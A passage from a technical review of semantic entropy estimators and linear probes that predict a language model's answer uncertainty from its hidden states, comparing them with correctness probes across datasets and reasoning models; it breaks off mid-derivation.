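If all ten answers differ, the coverage is zero and the alphabet size is undefined, so McCabe and colleagues add a second estimate of the number of meanings. It treats the answers as points in a network, weights each connection by the entailment model's probability that one answer follows from the other, and computes a count from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the network. This count equals the number of clusters if every judgement is a clear yes or no, but uncertain judgements make it fractional. Their hybrid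 estimator uses the larger of the two estimates, or only the network count when all the answers differ.

Measured against semantic entropy from 100 samples, the hybrid had the lowest mean squared error at ten samples for all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Mistral 7B on the biomedical dataset BioASQ, it reduced the mean squared error from 2.04 to 0.73. The root mean squared error therefore fell from about 1.4 to 0.85, which is still large for a label. The correction also overshot on three questions where a second meaning, very rare in the full 100 answers, appeared among the first ten. The hybrid estimate for these questions was about ten times too high.

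Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, propose a variant called SHADE for still smaller samples. It estimates coverage from the meanings that appear once and those that appear twice, and the estimate stays above zero when every answer is different. Five different answers, for instance, imply about 7.4 meanings. SHADE then combines this number with a smoother network count. When coverage is high it takes a weighted average of the two, and when coverage is low it uses a formula that stays close to the larger one. Finally, it adds (*k* − 1)/2*N*, where *k* is the number of observed clusters. (The text says that this term is subtracted, but the equation adds it.)

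With five samples, SHADE's estimate of the number of meanings was off by 2.86 on average, compared with 4.18 for counting the clusters. With ten samples, the two were off by 3.01 and 3.65. SHADE also had the highest mean AUROC for detecting errors with five samples, at 0.694 compared with 0.671 for plain frequency entropy. With ten samples, plain frequency entropy scored higher (0.705 compared with 0.694), even though SHADE's estimate of the number of meanings was still more accurate than the cluster count.

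These differences are too small to rely on. Pan and colleagues list discrete semantic entropy and plain frequency entropy as separate methods, although their definition makes them the same. The two methods' scores at ten samples should therefore match, but they differ by 0.056, about five times the gap between SHADE and plain frequency entropy.

### More prompts or more samples per prompt?

20,000 generated answers are enough to label 2,000 prompts with ten samples each, 4,000 with five, or 10,000 with two. Labels from fewer samples are less precise, but a probe can still learn from them if their errors cancel out over many prompts.

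A simple model shows when spreading the budget helps. Suppose we fit a linear probe with *d* weights to labels that are right on average, and that the random error in each label has variance *v*/*N*. Let τ² be the variance in the true entropy that the probe could not predict even with perfect labels. With a budget of *B* answers there are *B*/*N* prompts, and the extra squared error from having limited training data is roughly

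$$\frac{d}{B/N}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{v}{N}\right) = \frac{d\,(N\tau^2 + v)}{B}$$

This increases with *N*, so having many noisy labels is better than having fewer precise ones. The formula assumes far more prompts than weights, but probes on hidden states often have thousands of weights, so the formula indicates which choice is better but not by how much.

Entropy labels computed from a few samples are biased, and training on more prompts doesn't remove the bias. With two samples per prompt, each label is ln 2 if the answers differ in meaning and zero if they agree, so a probe trained on enough of these labels with squared error learns ln 2 times the probability of disagreement. That is a reasonable measure of semantic uncertainty, but it can rank questions differently from entropy. If the answers to one question are split evenly between two meanings, two samples disagree 50% of the time and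 the entropy is 0.69. If the answers to another question have one meaning 75% of the time and 25 other meanings 1% of the time each, two samples disagree only 44% of the time, but the entropy is 1.37.

Two-sample labels are thus a good choice when the probability of disagreement is an acceptable target, or when only a few thousand answers can be generated and random error is the main problem. With many more answers, random error becomes small but the downward bias remains, so extra samples per prompt become more useful. Extra samples are also the only way to use more computation once suitable prompts run out. The bias can change how a probe ranks questions, because it is usually larger for questions with many rare meanings. The Bayesian and hybrid estimators could make labels from about five samples more useful by reducing this bias.

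Ciosek, McCabe, Pan and their colleagues score their estimates directly and don't train probes or language models on them, so their experiments don't test this trade-off. A small test could use the answers that Ciosek and colleagues collected and said they would release, without generating more. For each model and dataset, there are 1,000 prompts with 100 answers per prompt. One probe could train on 160 prompts with ten answers each and another on 800 prompts with two each, so both would use 1,600 answers. Comparing their predictions on the remaining 200 prompts with semantic entropy estimated from all 100 answers would show which probe tracks it better.

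## How does a probe read semantic entropy from a model's activations?

Kossen and colleagues introduced the semantic entropy probe in 2024. It is a linear classifier, and more recent versions have the same basic design. Building one takes five steps.

1. Generate a greedy answer to each training question, always taking the most probable token, and store the hidden state at one token and one layer.
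2. Sample ten more answers to the same question at temperature 1.
3. Cluster the ten answers by meaning and compute their discrete semantic entropy.
4. Choose a threshold, and label each question "high" or "low".
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the stored hidden states.

The ten sampled answers only supply the label, while the probe's input comes from the greedy run.

The threshold γ in step 4 is the one that leaves the least squared variation within the two groups:

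$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_\gamma \left[\sum_{j:\,H_j<\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{j:\,H_j\ge\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}})^2\right]$$

Here *H*ⱼ is the semantic entropy of question *j*, and the barred terms are the averages of the two groups. Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.0. Splitting them into equal halves puts 0.5 in the high group and leaves a total squared variation of 1.27. A threshold anywhere between 0.5 and 1.6 reduces the total to 0.26, so the method labels four questions low and two high. On real data, Kossen and colleagues found this split only slightly better than equal halves, and *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) splits at the median.

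The logistic regression multiplies the hidden state *h* by a vector of weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the result to a probability:

$$P(\text{high} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

For their summary results, Kossen and colleagues join the hidden states of five adjacent layers. For Llama 2 7B, this gives the probe 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 inputs, each with its own weight, but they train it on only 2,000 questions. With ten times as many weights as examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, so the fitting procedure has to penalise large weights. Kossen and colleagues use the default penalty of a standard software library, and *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* uses one ten times as strong.

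Binary labels discard information, since questions with entropies of 1.6 and 2.0 get the same label. The probe still outputs a graded score, but it isn't trained to rank those two questions by entropy. Kossen and colleagues also tried soft labels, which rise smoothly from 0 to 1 around the threshold, but saw no improvement in early tests.

### Where to read the hidden state

Kossen and colleagues read the hidden state at either the last token of the prompt or the last token of the answer before the end-of-sequence token. Either state can carry information from all the preceding text, because the model computes each token's hidden state using the tokens before it.

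Reading at the last prompt token requires one pass over the prompt and no generated text, so a system can decline a question or send it to a larger model before generating an answer. Reading at the last answer token requires a complete answer. This adds almost no computation if the user was going to receive the answer anyway, but if the system then withholds it, the generation was wasted. With a 100-token prompt and a 10-token answer, the model processes 100 tokens to reach the last prompt token and 110 to reach the last answer token. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before the answer, the second number rises to 1,110.

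A question has one semantic entropy whichever answer the model gives, but the hidden state at the end of an answer depends on that answer. A probe trained on greedy answers may therefore give different scores to two sampled answers to the same question.

The best layer to probe depends on the length of the answer. For short answers, averaging about 15 characters, Kossen and colleagues found that later layers generally predicted semantic entropy better, and they chose the last five layers for Llama 2 7B. For full sentences of about 100 characters, the best layer was more often in the middle of the network. They suggest that layers near the output mostly help predict the next token, which in a sentence often depends more on grammar than on the uncertain fact.

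That suggestion also points to a simple explanation for some of the short-answer results. If the answer is one word, the probabilities of the first token already reflect much of the model's uncertainty, and the final layer at the last prompt token determines those probabilities. A probe there may be recovering the entropy of the next token. When the answer begins "The capital of", the first token's probabilities reflect much less of the uncertainty, so a probe that still works must use other information.

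Phillips and colleagues chose one layer for each of seven newer models and read the hidden states at the last prompt token. Six of the seven layers were between 50% and 68% of the way through the network, but the best layer for Ministral 8B was the 34th of 36. Anyone building a probe for a new model should therefore test all the layers, which takes little computation once the hidden states are stored.

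### How closely probes track semantic entropy

For short answers, Kossen and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the layer, model and dataset. A probe ranks three in ten pairs of questions in the wrong order at an AUROC of 0.7, and one in twenty at 0.95. These figures are for the last answer token, and those for the last prompt token were slightly lower. The probes also worked at both positions for sentence-length answers from Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B.

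In these tests, the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and the models dated from 2023 and 2024. Phillips and colleagues repeated the method on newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but they measured how well the probes predicted wrong answers, which is only indirect evidence of how well the probes track semantic entropy. The table compares the AUROC of the probe, read before generation, with that of semantic entropy computed from 32 samples. MMLU is a set of exam questions, and Phillips and colleagues used only those that make sense without multiple-choice options.

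| Model | Layer read (TriviaQA) | TriviaQA: probe / 32 samples | MMLU: probe / 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 24 of 36 | 0.762 / 0.816 | 0.595 / 0.637 |
| Qwen3 4B | 20 of 36 | 0.783 / 0.786 | 0.643 / 0.605 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 32 | 0.744 / 0.851 | 0.649 / 0.706 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19 of 28 | 0.757 / 0.806 | 0.644 / 0.701 |
| Ministral 8B | 34 of 36 | 0.771 / 0.805 | 0.628 / 0.693 |
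| SmolLM3 3B | 19 of 36 | 0.787 / 0.831 | 0.663 / 0.688 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19 of 34 | 0.706 / 0.731 | 0.578 / 0.613 |

The probe loses 0.045 on average on TriviaQA and 0.035 on MMLU. The loss varies widely, from 0.003 for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA to 0.107 for Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU, the Qwen3 4B probe scores higher than the sampled semantic entropy it was trained to imitate, so it must rank the questions differently. One possible reason is that sampled semantic entropy is zero whenever all the answers agree, whereas the probe gives those questions different scores, and some of the differences may help to identify errors. With only 1,000 test questions, some of the gap could also be chance.

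Phillips and colleagues made a more direct measurement with a model they trained to predict the distribution of answer embeddings. They correlated the spread it predicted from the prompt with the spread of the 32 sampled answers. Averaged over 16 configurations, the rank correlation was 0.60 for Ministral 8B, 0.42 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.32 for Qwen3 4B, with some Qwen3 4B configurations giving correlations close to zero. Phillips and colleagues suggest that in such cases the uncertainty isn't accessible from the hidden state they chose. But the linear probe for Qwen3 4B predicted errors on TriviaQA almost as well as 32 samples did, so the hidden state evidently contains something useful. Predicting a whole distribution may be harder to learn from 4,000 prompts.

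Larger predictors did not help, which suggests that the input limits the result more than predictor size. Richer inputs gave mixed results. Joining the last prompt token's hidden states from the three deepest layers raised the correlation from 0.60 to 0.63 for Ministral 8B and from 0.42 to 0.43 for Llama 3.2 3B, but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.20 for Qwen3 4B, probably through overfitting. Another option is to use more of the prompt. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) forecasts a Qwen model's average activations over an answer from either the final prompt token alone or a summary of the whole prompt in 32 segments.

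### What the probe may be detecting

A probe can reach a high AUROC by detecting features of the question that merely correlate with semantic entropy. Kossen and colleagues warn about this for BioASQ, where the probes for Llama 2 7B scored very high even in early layers. BioASQ contains many yes-no questions, which usually have low semantic entropy because they have few possible answers. Llama 2 7B gets most BioASQ questions wrong and tends to have high entropy on those that aren't yes-no questions, so a probe can do well just by recognising the yes-no questions.

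A classifier that detects only the type of question can score as well as a real probe. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 40% of the questions are yes-no questions and 90% of those have low entropy, while 80% of the other questions have high entropy. A classifier that flags every question that isn't yes-no would flag 92% of the high-entropy questions and 25% of the low-entropy ones. Its AUROC would be 0.84, in the middle of the range that the real probes achieved. Scoring the probe separately within each type of question would remove this effect.

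Kossen and colleagues also tested the probe by changing the model's uncertainty while keeping the question the same. TriviaQA comes with passages that contain the answers, and their other experiments leave these passages out. Adding them raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its mean semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's output, which had been concentrated around 0.9, also fell, although no training prompt had included a passage. If the probe had responded only to the subject or type of the question, its output would not have changed.

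This is good evidence, but it has two weaknesses. The same model has an accuracy of 64.8% on TriviaQA with short answers in the paper's table, and nothing in the paper explains why its accuracy without passages was only 26% in this test. The passages also make the prompt much longer and add relevant facts to it, so the probe's output might have fallen because of the added text itself. Adding irrelevant passages of the same length would test this, because the output should stay high if the probe tracks semantic entropy.

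*Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on interpreting signals about a model's future behaviour, gives three reasons a probe might succeed, more than one of which can be true. The hidden state may encode relations in the task, the model may have worked out the consequences of different options, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the property from other information. For semantic entropy, a hidden state might represent several candidate answers and their relative strengths, or only that a name in the question is rare. A probe could work in either case, but one that relies on rarity would be unreliable when the model is unsure about a famous person.

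One way to separate these cases is to train a probe on another model's hidden states for the same questions. If that probe predicts the first model's semantic entropy equally well, the information probably comes from the question. If a probe trained on the first model's own hidden states predicts it better, that would suggest those states contain something specific to that model.

Evidence from inside the network is mixed. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) converted each layer's hidden state into token probabilities and tracked the probability of the model's final prediction across layers. Across five models and 11 datasets, the curves for right and wrong predictions were largely the same, with confidence rising abruptly at similar layers. They conclude that simple methods may not be able to detect uncertainty while a model is running.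 However, they treated wrong predictions as the uncertain ones, which leaves out uncertain predictions that turn out right. They also tracked only one probability per layer, whereas a probe can use thousands of numbers that have little effect on that probability. Their result is evidence against detecting uncertainty from the layer at which a model settles on its answer, but not against linear probes in general.

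Changing the activations is a stronger test than reading them. *U-Space* (2026) identifies directions in the hidden states for four categories of uncertainty, including ambiguity. It then adds a multiple of one direction to the hidden states while the model processes the prompt or reasons. If the answers change in the expected way, the direction affects what the model generates. The weights of a semantic entropy probe also define a direction, so researchers could add it to the hidden states and check whether the sampled answers become more varied.

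### When a model can anticipate its own answers

Pretraining may lead a model to compute the spread of its answers before it starts to write. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* for base models, which have been pretrained on text but not trained further. They define a model's semantic confidence as the probability of the most likely meaning among its answers. The model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches how often that meaning is right, so that it is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

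Suppose a base model has 70% confidence on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its prediction loss by making every wording of its top meaning less likely on those questions. Moving from 70% to 60% means changing the odds from 2.33 to 1.5, so the probability of each such wording has to be multiplied by 0.64 before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Since a language model sets probabilities one token at a time, it must spread this change over the tokens:

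$$\tilde p(z_i \mid z_{<i}, x) \propto p(z_i \mid z_{<i}, x)\,\bigl(1 - 0.36\, g_i\bigr)$$

where *g*ᵢ is the chance that an answer beginning with the tokens up to *z*ᵢ ends up with the top meaning. If the top meaning is Paris, the first token "Paris" has a *g* close to 1 and gets multiplied by 0.64. An opening such as "It's" might lead to Paris only 70% of the time and gets multiplied by 0.75. The adjustment starts with the first token, so the model needs an estimate of its own semantic confidence before it has written anything.

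Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They also prove that the adjustment takes only a small extra computation if the model already has the values of *g*. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn. They therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated wherever it can easily predict the distribution of its own answers from the question.

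Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments, with 50 sampled answers per question. Base models that answered immediately were well calibrated in nearly all of them, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. They also tested whether models can learn to predict their own answers. They trained small add-on weights for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes so that each model would state, without writing any reasoning, the final answer it was likely to reach on grade-school mathematics problems. Models that did this more accurately were also better calibrated.

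This gives a plausible reason for a hidden state at the end of a prompt to contain information about semantic entropy, but it doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can find it. Fine-tuning changes how the model processes the question, whereas a probe can use only what the activations already contain. The argument also concerns the probability of the top meaning, which doesn't determine the entropy. If the top meaning has probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 when one other meaning has the rest and 1.50 when five others share it equally.

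Further training after pretraining can worsen calibration. A version of Mistral 7B trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, was much worse calibrated than the base model or a version trained only to imitate example answers. Poor calibration weakens the link between semantic entropy and errors, but an overconfident model's activations can still reveal how varied its answers will be. Most of the models Phillips and colleagues tested had been through such training, and the probes still predicted errors.

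### Models that reason before answering

When a model reasons before answering, the spread of its final answers is harder to predict from the prompt. We can still measure the spread by sampling ten complete responses and comparing their final answers, but the model may not have computed anything like it when it starts to write. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) studied GPT-3.5 and found evidence that choosing one token over another likely one can change the final outcome. For a probe to predict the spread from a hidden state at the end of the prompt, that state would have to reflect the outcomes of all these possible choices.

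Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected reasoning to break calibration, and on mathematics it did. Base models were calibrated when they answered at once but underconfident when they reasoned first. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up much less than 100% of the samples. Semantic entropy can then be high on questions the model would get right by majority vote, so it is a worse reason to abstain even when a probe predicts it accurately.

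Reading the hidden state after the reasoning measures something else. Let *A* be the final answer and *R* the reasoning. The entropy of the answer given the question *x* splits into two parts:

$$H(A \mid x) = H(A \mid x, R) + I(A; R \mid x)$$

The first term is the average uncertainty left once the reasoning is complete, and the second is the uncertainty that the reasoning resolves. If a model reaches 12 in 60% of its attempts and 15 in the other 40%, and always gives the answer its reasoning reached, the total is 0.67 nats, all of it in the second term. The next-token probabilities at the end of any one attempt show complete certainty.

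*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) observed this collapse in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reasons about images. The entropy of its answer token had an AUROC of 0.492 for detecting errors, no better than guessing, while entropy measured over the reasoning reached 0.647. The collapse is not universal, since answer entropy in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking still had an AUROC of 0.716, against 0.759 for the reasoning. These are token entropies, and a probe trained on semantic entropy from complete responses might still detect uncertainty in the hidden state when the answer token's entropy is low.

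Probes trained on correctness labels suggest that some information about whether a model will be right is available early. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained a linear probe on the final layer to predict whether a reasoning model would eventually be right. After eight tokens of reasoning, the probe's AUROC was above 0.80, compared with 0.59 for a baseline that combined next-token entropy with length. The model could hardly have solved the problem in eight tokens, so the probe probably relied largely on how hard the question looked. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) got a macro F1 score of about 0.7 on mathematics problems from a probe that read only the question.

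A probe can also predict the final answer. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trains linear classifiers on layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, at the last prompt token, to predict which multiple-choice option the model will choose after reasoning. If such a classifier learns accurate probabilities for the options, the entropy of those probabilities estimates the semantic entropy. One sampled answer per training question is enough, because the classifier learns the probabilities from many similar questions. The method needs a fixed list of answers, so it doesn't directly apply to open-ended questions.

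Other work reads the hidden states during the reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found a "myopic" planning horizon. Its probe for the final answer became much more accurate at particular positions in the reasoning, and the paper uses the positions with the lowest predicted answer entropy to judge confidence in the whole response. *U-Space* takes a single uncertainty estimate at the marker that ends the reasoning, but can also score every earlier token.

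Training a semantic entropy probe for these positions would require labels that change as the reasoning proceeds. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) provides a way to compute them by sampling one line of reasoning, stopping it at successive points, sampling many continuations from each point, and counting the final answers. With ten evenly spaced points and ten continuations from each, labelling one question takes about as many tokens as generating 50 complete responses, compared with ten responses for a single label at the end of the prompt.

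## Are semantic-entropy labels better supervision than correctness labels?

A semantic entropy probe and a correctness probe can both read the same hidden state and rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong. They need to differ only in their training labels. On questions that resemble the training set, correctness labels often work better, usually by a small margin. We might expect this because they record errors directly, whereas semantic entropy measures disagreement between sampled answers, which is only a sign of error. On new kinds of question, semantic entropy labels worked better in a 2024 comparison by Kossen and colleagues.

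### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Kossen and colleagues trained semantic entropy probes and correctness probes on TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ Open and BioASQ. Both kinds used the same type of logistic regression and the same number of training questions (2,000 for short answers and 1,000 for full sentences). The table shows the semantic entropy probe's AUROC for predicting wrong answers minus the correctness probe's, in points of 0.01. Each figure is an average over datasets, with its standard error.

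| Model and answer length | Same dataset | Unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, short | +2.8 ± 1.4 | +10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini, short | +2.1 ± 0.8 | +9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, short | −0.5 ± 2.6 | +7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, short | +1.3 ± 0.7 | +7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, sentence | −1.9 ± 7.5 | +2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, sentence | −2.0 ± 2.1 | +6.2 ± 1.9 |

On familiar datasets, the differences are small, some positive and some negative, and only the one for Phi-3 is more than twice its standard error. On unseen datasets, all six differences are positive and more than twice their standard errors.

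The paper describes the split between training and test data in two ways. The captions of its layer-by-layer figures describe training each probe on every dataset except the one it is tested on. The main text and the appendix instead describe training each probe on one dataset and testing it on the other three. According to the appendix, the tables use this second procedure, so the gains above come from probes trained on a single dataset.

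That makes the test hard for a correctness probe. When it trains on only one dataset, any feature that happens to accompany wrong answers there looks useful. Training on three datasets would show which features work in only one of them, so the gap might be smaller for a developer who has several labelled datasets.

The probes differed in their layers as well as their labels. Kossen and colleagues chose the best five adjacent layers for each kind of probe separately, based on its scores on familiar data. For Mistral 7B, the semantic entropy probe used layers 28 to 32 and the correctness probe used layers 12 to 16. For Llama 3 70B, they used layers 76 to 80 and 31 to 35, respectively. Some of the gain could therefore come from probes on late layers generalizing better to new data.

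Layer choice can't explain all of the semantic entropy probe's advantage. For short answers from Llama 2 70B, the two probes read almost the same layers (76 to 80 and 75 to 79), and the semantic entropy probe still gained 7.9 points. Kossen and colleagues also compared the two probes at each layer of Llama 2 7B and found the semantic entropy probe consistently ahead on unseen datasets. The sentence-length result for Llama 2 70B is further complicated because only the semantic entropy probe was trained on data that excluded middling entropy values.

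BioASQ might account for much of the average gain for Llama 2 7B. Kossen and colleagues report that the difference was particularly large on this dataset, where the probe may have just recognised the yes-no questions. But the small standard error limits how much BioASQ could have raised the average. If the standard error describes the spread over four datasets, BioASQ's gain was at most about 11.6 points, and the other three datasets averaged at least 6.4.

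### Newer models on familiar questions

Phillips and colleagues also trained correctness probes for their seven newer models. Like their semantic entropy probes, these read the last token of the prompt, and each probe used the layer where it performed best. Training and test questions came from the same dataset.

| Score | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.759 | 0.628 |
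| Semantic entropy from 32 samples | 0.804 | 0.663 |

The correctness probe did better on TriviaQA for six of the seven models, all except Ministral 8B. Most of these leads were under three points, and each AUROC, measured on 1,000 test questions, is uncertain by about 1.5 points. The lead was clearer on MMLU, ranging from under two points for two models to 10.3 points for Qwen3 8B.

The bottom row of the table suggests different reasons for the two results. On TriviaQA, sampled semantic entropy beats the correctness probe, so a probe that predicted it perfectly would too. The semantic entropy probe falls behind the correctness probe because it scores 0.045 lower than sampled semantic entropy. Better probes or more training questions could reverse the order.

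On MMLU, sampled semantic entropy scores lower on average than the correctness probe. Training the semantic-entropy probe on more unlabelled questions would bring it closer to sampled semantic entropy, but even a perfect match would still score lower than the correctness probe. MMLU contains many questions that require reasoning, and Phillips and colleagues cite earlier work that found the spread of answers less informative for reasoning than for factual recall.

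These results differ less from the 2024 ones than they seem to. When Kossen and colleagues labeled short answers by word overlap, the semantic-entropy probe did better in three of four settings on familiar data. When they labeled sentence-length answers with a judge model, the correctness probe did better by about two points. Phillips and colleagues also used a judge model, and the correctness probe again did better. Word overlap marks some right answers as wrong because of their phrasing, so a judge model may give the correctness probe more accurate training labels. The evidence for this explanation is weak because answer length and the language models also changed.

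The tests on familiar data also favour the correctness probe because the same judge labels both the training answers and the test answers. If the judge tends to mark long answers wrong, for example, the correctness probe can learn to predict those labels and score better for it, even when the long answers are right. The semantic entropy probe isn't trained on the judge's labels, so it can't learn this bias from them. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a single judge, Qwen3-8B, and can't rule out bias. Grading the test answers by hand, or with an unrelated judge, would show how much of the correctness probe's lead remains.

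### How far correctness probes fall on new data

A larger study shows how much worse correctness probes can perform when the questions change. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) trained probes for five language models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They trained on up to 30,000 questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several passages) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions). They used two other datasets, one of claims to verify and one of mathematics problems, only for testing.

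All the probes learned from correctness labels, but they had different inputs. One read the final layer's hidden states. Another read how widely each attention head spread its attention. An attention head is a component that, for each token, assigns weights adding up to one to that token and those before it. If *p*ⱼ is the weight on token *j*, the spread is

$$1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

which is 0 when all the weight falls on one token and 0.9 when ten tokens share it equally. Averaging over tokens gives one number per head, or between 448 and 4,096 numbers for the five models.

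| Input to the correctness probe | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Final-layer hidden states | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Attention spread per head | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Share of attention on the supplied context | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Changes in hidden states between layers | 0.77 | 0.49 |

The hidden-state probe loses about two thirds of its advantage over guessing, while the attention-spread probe loses about one third. The two columns cover different test sets because only the second includes the two held-out datasets. When Ostmeier and colleagues compared scores on the same models and datasets, the hidden-state probe lost 0.299 and the attention-spread probe lost 0.131.

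The paper's main text also gives 0.739 for a hidden-state probe on new data, but its appendix gives 0.62. The lower number is more plausible because a drop of 0.299 from 0.87 can't leave 0.739. The attention-spread probe scored roughly 0.739 after the same change of data, so the main text probably reports the number for the wrong probe.

The hidden-state probe may have been at a disadvantage because it used only the final layer, while the attention features came from every layer. Kossen and colleagues found that correctness probes for three of their models worked best in the middle of the network. The attention features also have a weakness, since their plain average, without any training, scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on the three Qwen3 models but only 0.536, close to guessing, on Llama 3.1 8B.

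This study trained no probes on semantic-entropy labels, so it can't show which label is better. It does show that how much performance a correctness probe loses on new data depends heavily on the probe's input. One probe trained on correctness labels nearly stopped working on new data, while another with a different input remained useful.

Phillips and colleagues provide a further clue about supervision from sampled answers. They tested how well their distribution-predicting model, whose training targets are embeddings of sampled answers, transferred between TriviaQA and MMLU for three language models. Its score fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on average. However, they didn't test the two probes this way, and their model's scores had less room to fall because they were only 0.64 to 0.75 before the transfer.

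### Why the gap might appear

Kossen and colleagues suggest that the semantic entropy probe does better on new data partly because semantic entropy is a property of the model, so the model's hidden states are likely to reflect it. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world. A model may be in much the same state when it wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia as when it correctly names Paris as the capital of France, which would give a probe little basis for distinguishing the wrong answer from the right one.

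On data similar to their training data, semantic entropy probes predicted high and low entropy considerably better than correctness probes predicted right and wrong answers. This supports the claim that semantic entropy is easier to read from hidden states, but part of the difference may come from how the labels were made. The threshold between high and low entropy tends to fall where few questions lie, so there are fewer borderline cases. Correctness labels based on word overlap also contain errors that no probe could predict from the model's uncertainty.

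Even if semantic entropy is easier to predict than correctness, that also doesn't explain why the gap appears mainly on new data. If correctness were only harder to predict, the correctness probe should do worse on familiar questions too, but there the two kinds of probe perform about equally. The correctness probe must be relying on something that works in one dataset and fails in another.

The other suggested reason is that a correctness probe may learn features that predict errors only in its training set. Suppose a model gets most of the sports questions in one dataset wrong because they concern obscure players. A probe can score well by predicting an error whenever a question is about sports. If the next dataset asks about famous players, the same rule will predict errors for many correct answers. Ostmeier and colleagues' results fit this account, because hidden states contain a lot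 of information about the topic. The spread of attention probably contains less, so a probe that uses it has fewer such rules to learn.

A semantic entropy probe could learn the same rule, since answers about obscure players are also likely to differ in meaning. Its labels have one advantage, though, because the same procedure produces them on every dataset. Correctness labels depend on each dataset's reference answers, which follow different conventions. If one dataset's references give full dates and the model gives only years, word overlap may mark most answers about dates as wrong. A correctness probe can then learn to predict an error whenever the question asks for a date, and that prediction will fail on a dataset whose references give only years. The entailment model also makes mistakes, but it is likely to make similar ones on every dataset.

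Results for Llama 2 70B allow a rough check. The semantic entropy probe's gain on unseen datasets was 7.9 points when short answers were scored by word overlap, and 2.2 points when sentence-length answers were scored by a judge model. A judge is less sensitive to the wording of the references, so we would expect a smaller gain if these conventions mattered. But the number of training questions, the layers and the filtering of the entropy labels also changed, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

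A cleaner experiment would train four probes on the same questions, one for each combination of label (semantic entropy or correctness) and input (hidden states or attention spread), and test them all on new datasets. Ostmeier and colleagues mention training their attention probe on semantic entropy labels as future work. If semantic entropy is a better label in itself, it should help with both inputs. If it helps mainly by keeping a probe from learning about topics, it should help much less with attention spread. Repeating the experiment with one, two and three training datasets would also show whether correctness labels work as well as semantic entropy labels when they come from more varied data.

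### The probe in OpenHalDet

The OpenHalDet benchmark by Li and colleagues appears to offer another comparison, since it includes both a method called a semantic entropy probe and SAPLMA, a classifier that learns from correctness labels. Averaged over question-answering datasets, both have an AUROC (times 100) of 81.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, but the probe scores lower than SAPLMA for Llama 3.2 3B (65.8 versus 76.0), Qwen3 8B (64.8 versus 80.9) and Qwen3 14B (72.9 versus 74.0). A reader might conclude from these scores that correctness labels are much better for some models.

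That conclusion would be unsafe, because the benchmark's "semantic entropy probe" seems to be trained on correctness labels as well. The appendix describes it as a supervised probe fitted only to answers that the judge marked as correct or hallucinated. Semantic entropy labels wouldn't need those marks. But a table in the same appendix lists the probe's training signal as semantic entropy.

The scores also suggest that the probe was trained on correctness labels. On mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy from five samples predicts errors little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 50.9, while the probe reaches 82.5. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy would be very unlikely to predict errors that well when semantic entropy is almost unrelated to them. On question answering, the probe again beats sampled semantic entropy, 81.0 to 62.5.

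The released code should show which labels the probe was trained on. Even if they were semantic entropy labels, the scores would not measure how well the probe handles new kinds of question, because the benchmark trains and tests each probe on the same dataset. The two methods may also differ in their inputs. The semantic entropy probe joins the hidden states at the end of the prompt and the end of the answer, whereas for other methods the benchmark averages over the answer's tokens by default.

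### Consistent errors

Semantic entropy labels have two limitations that better probes can't remove. The more serious is that they miss consistent errors, which are wrong answers that the model repeats in nearly every sample, such as Sydney as Australia's capital. Semantic entropy is low for such a question, so a probe trained on these labels learns to give it the same score as a question the model reliably answers correctly. A correctness label marks the answer as wrong, but a correctness probe can learn from this only if the hidden states differ in some way from those for right answers.

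Published AUROC scores limit how common such errors can be. A wrong answer with zero entropy can never rank above a right one. At best it ties with the right answers that also have zero entropy, and a tie counts as half a success. If *q* is the share of wrong answers with zero entropy and *r* is the share of right answers with zero entropy, then

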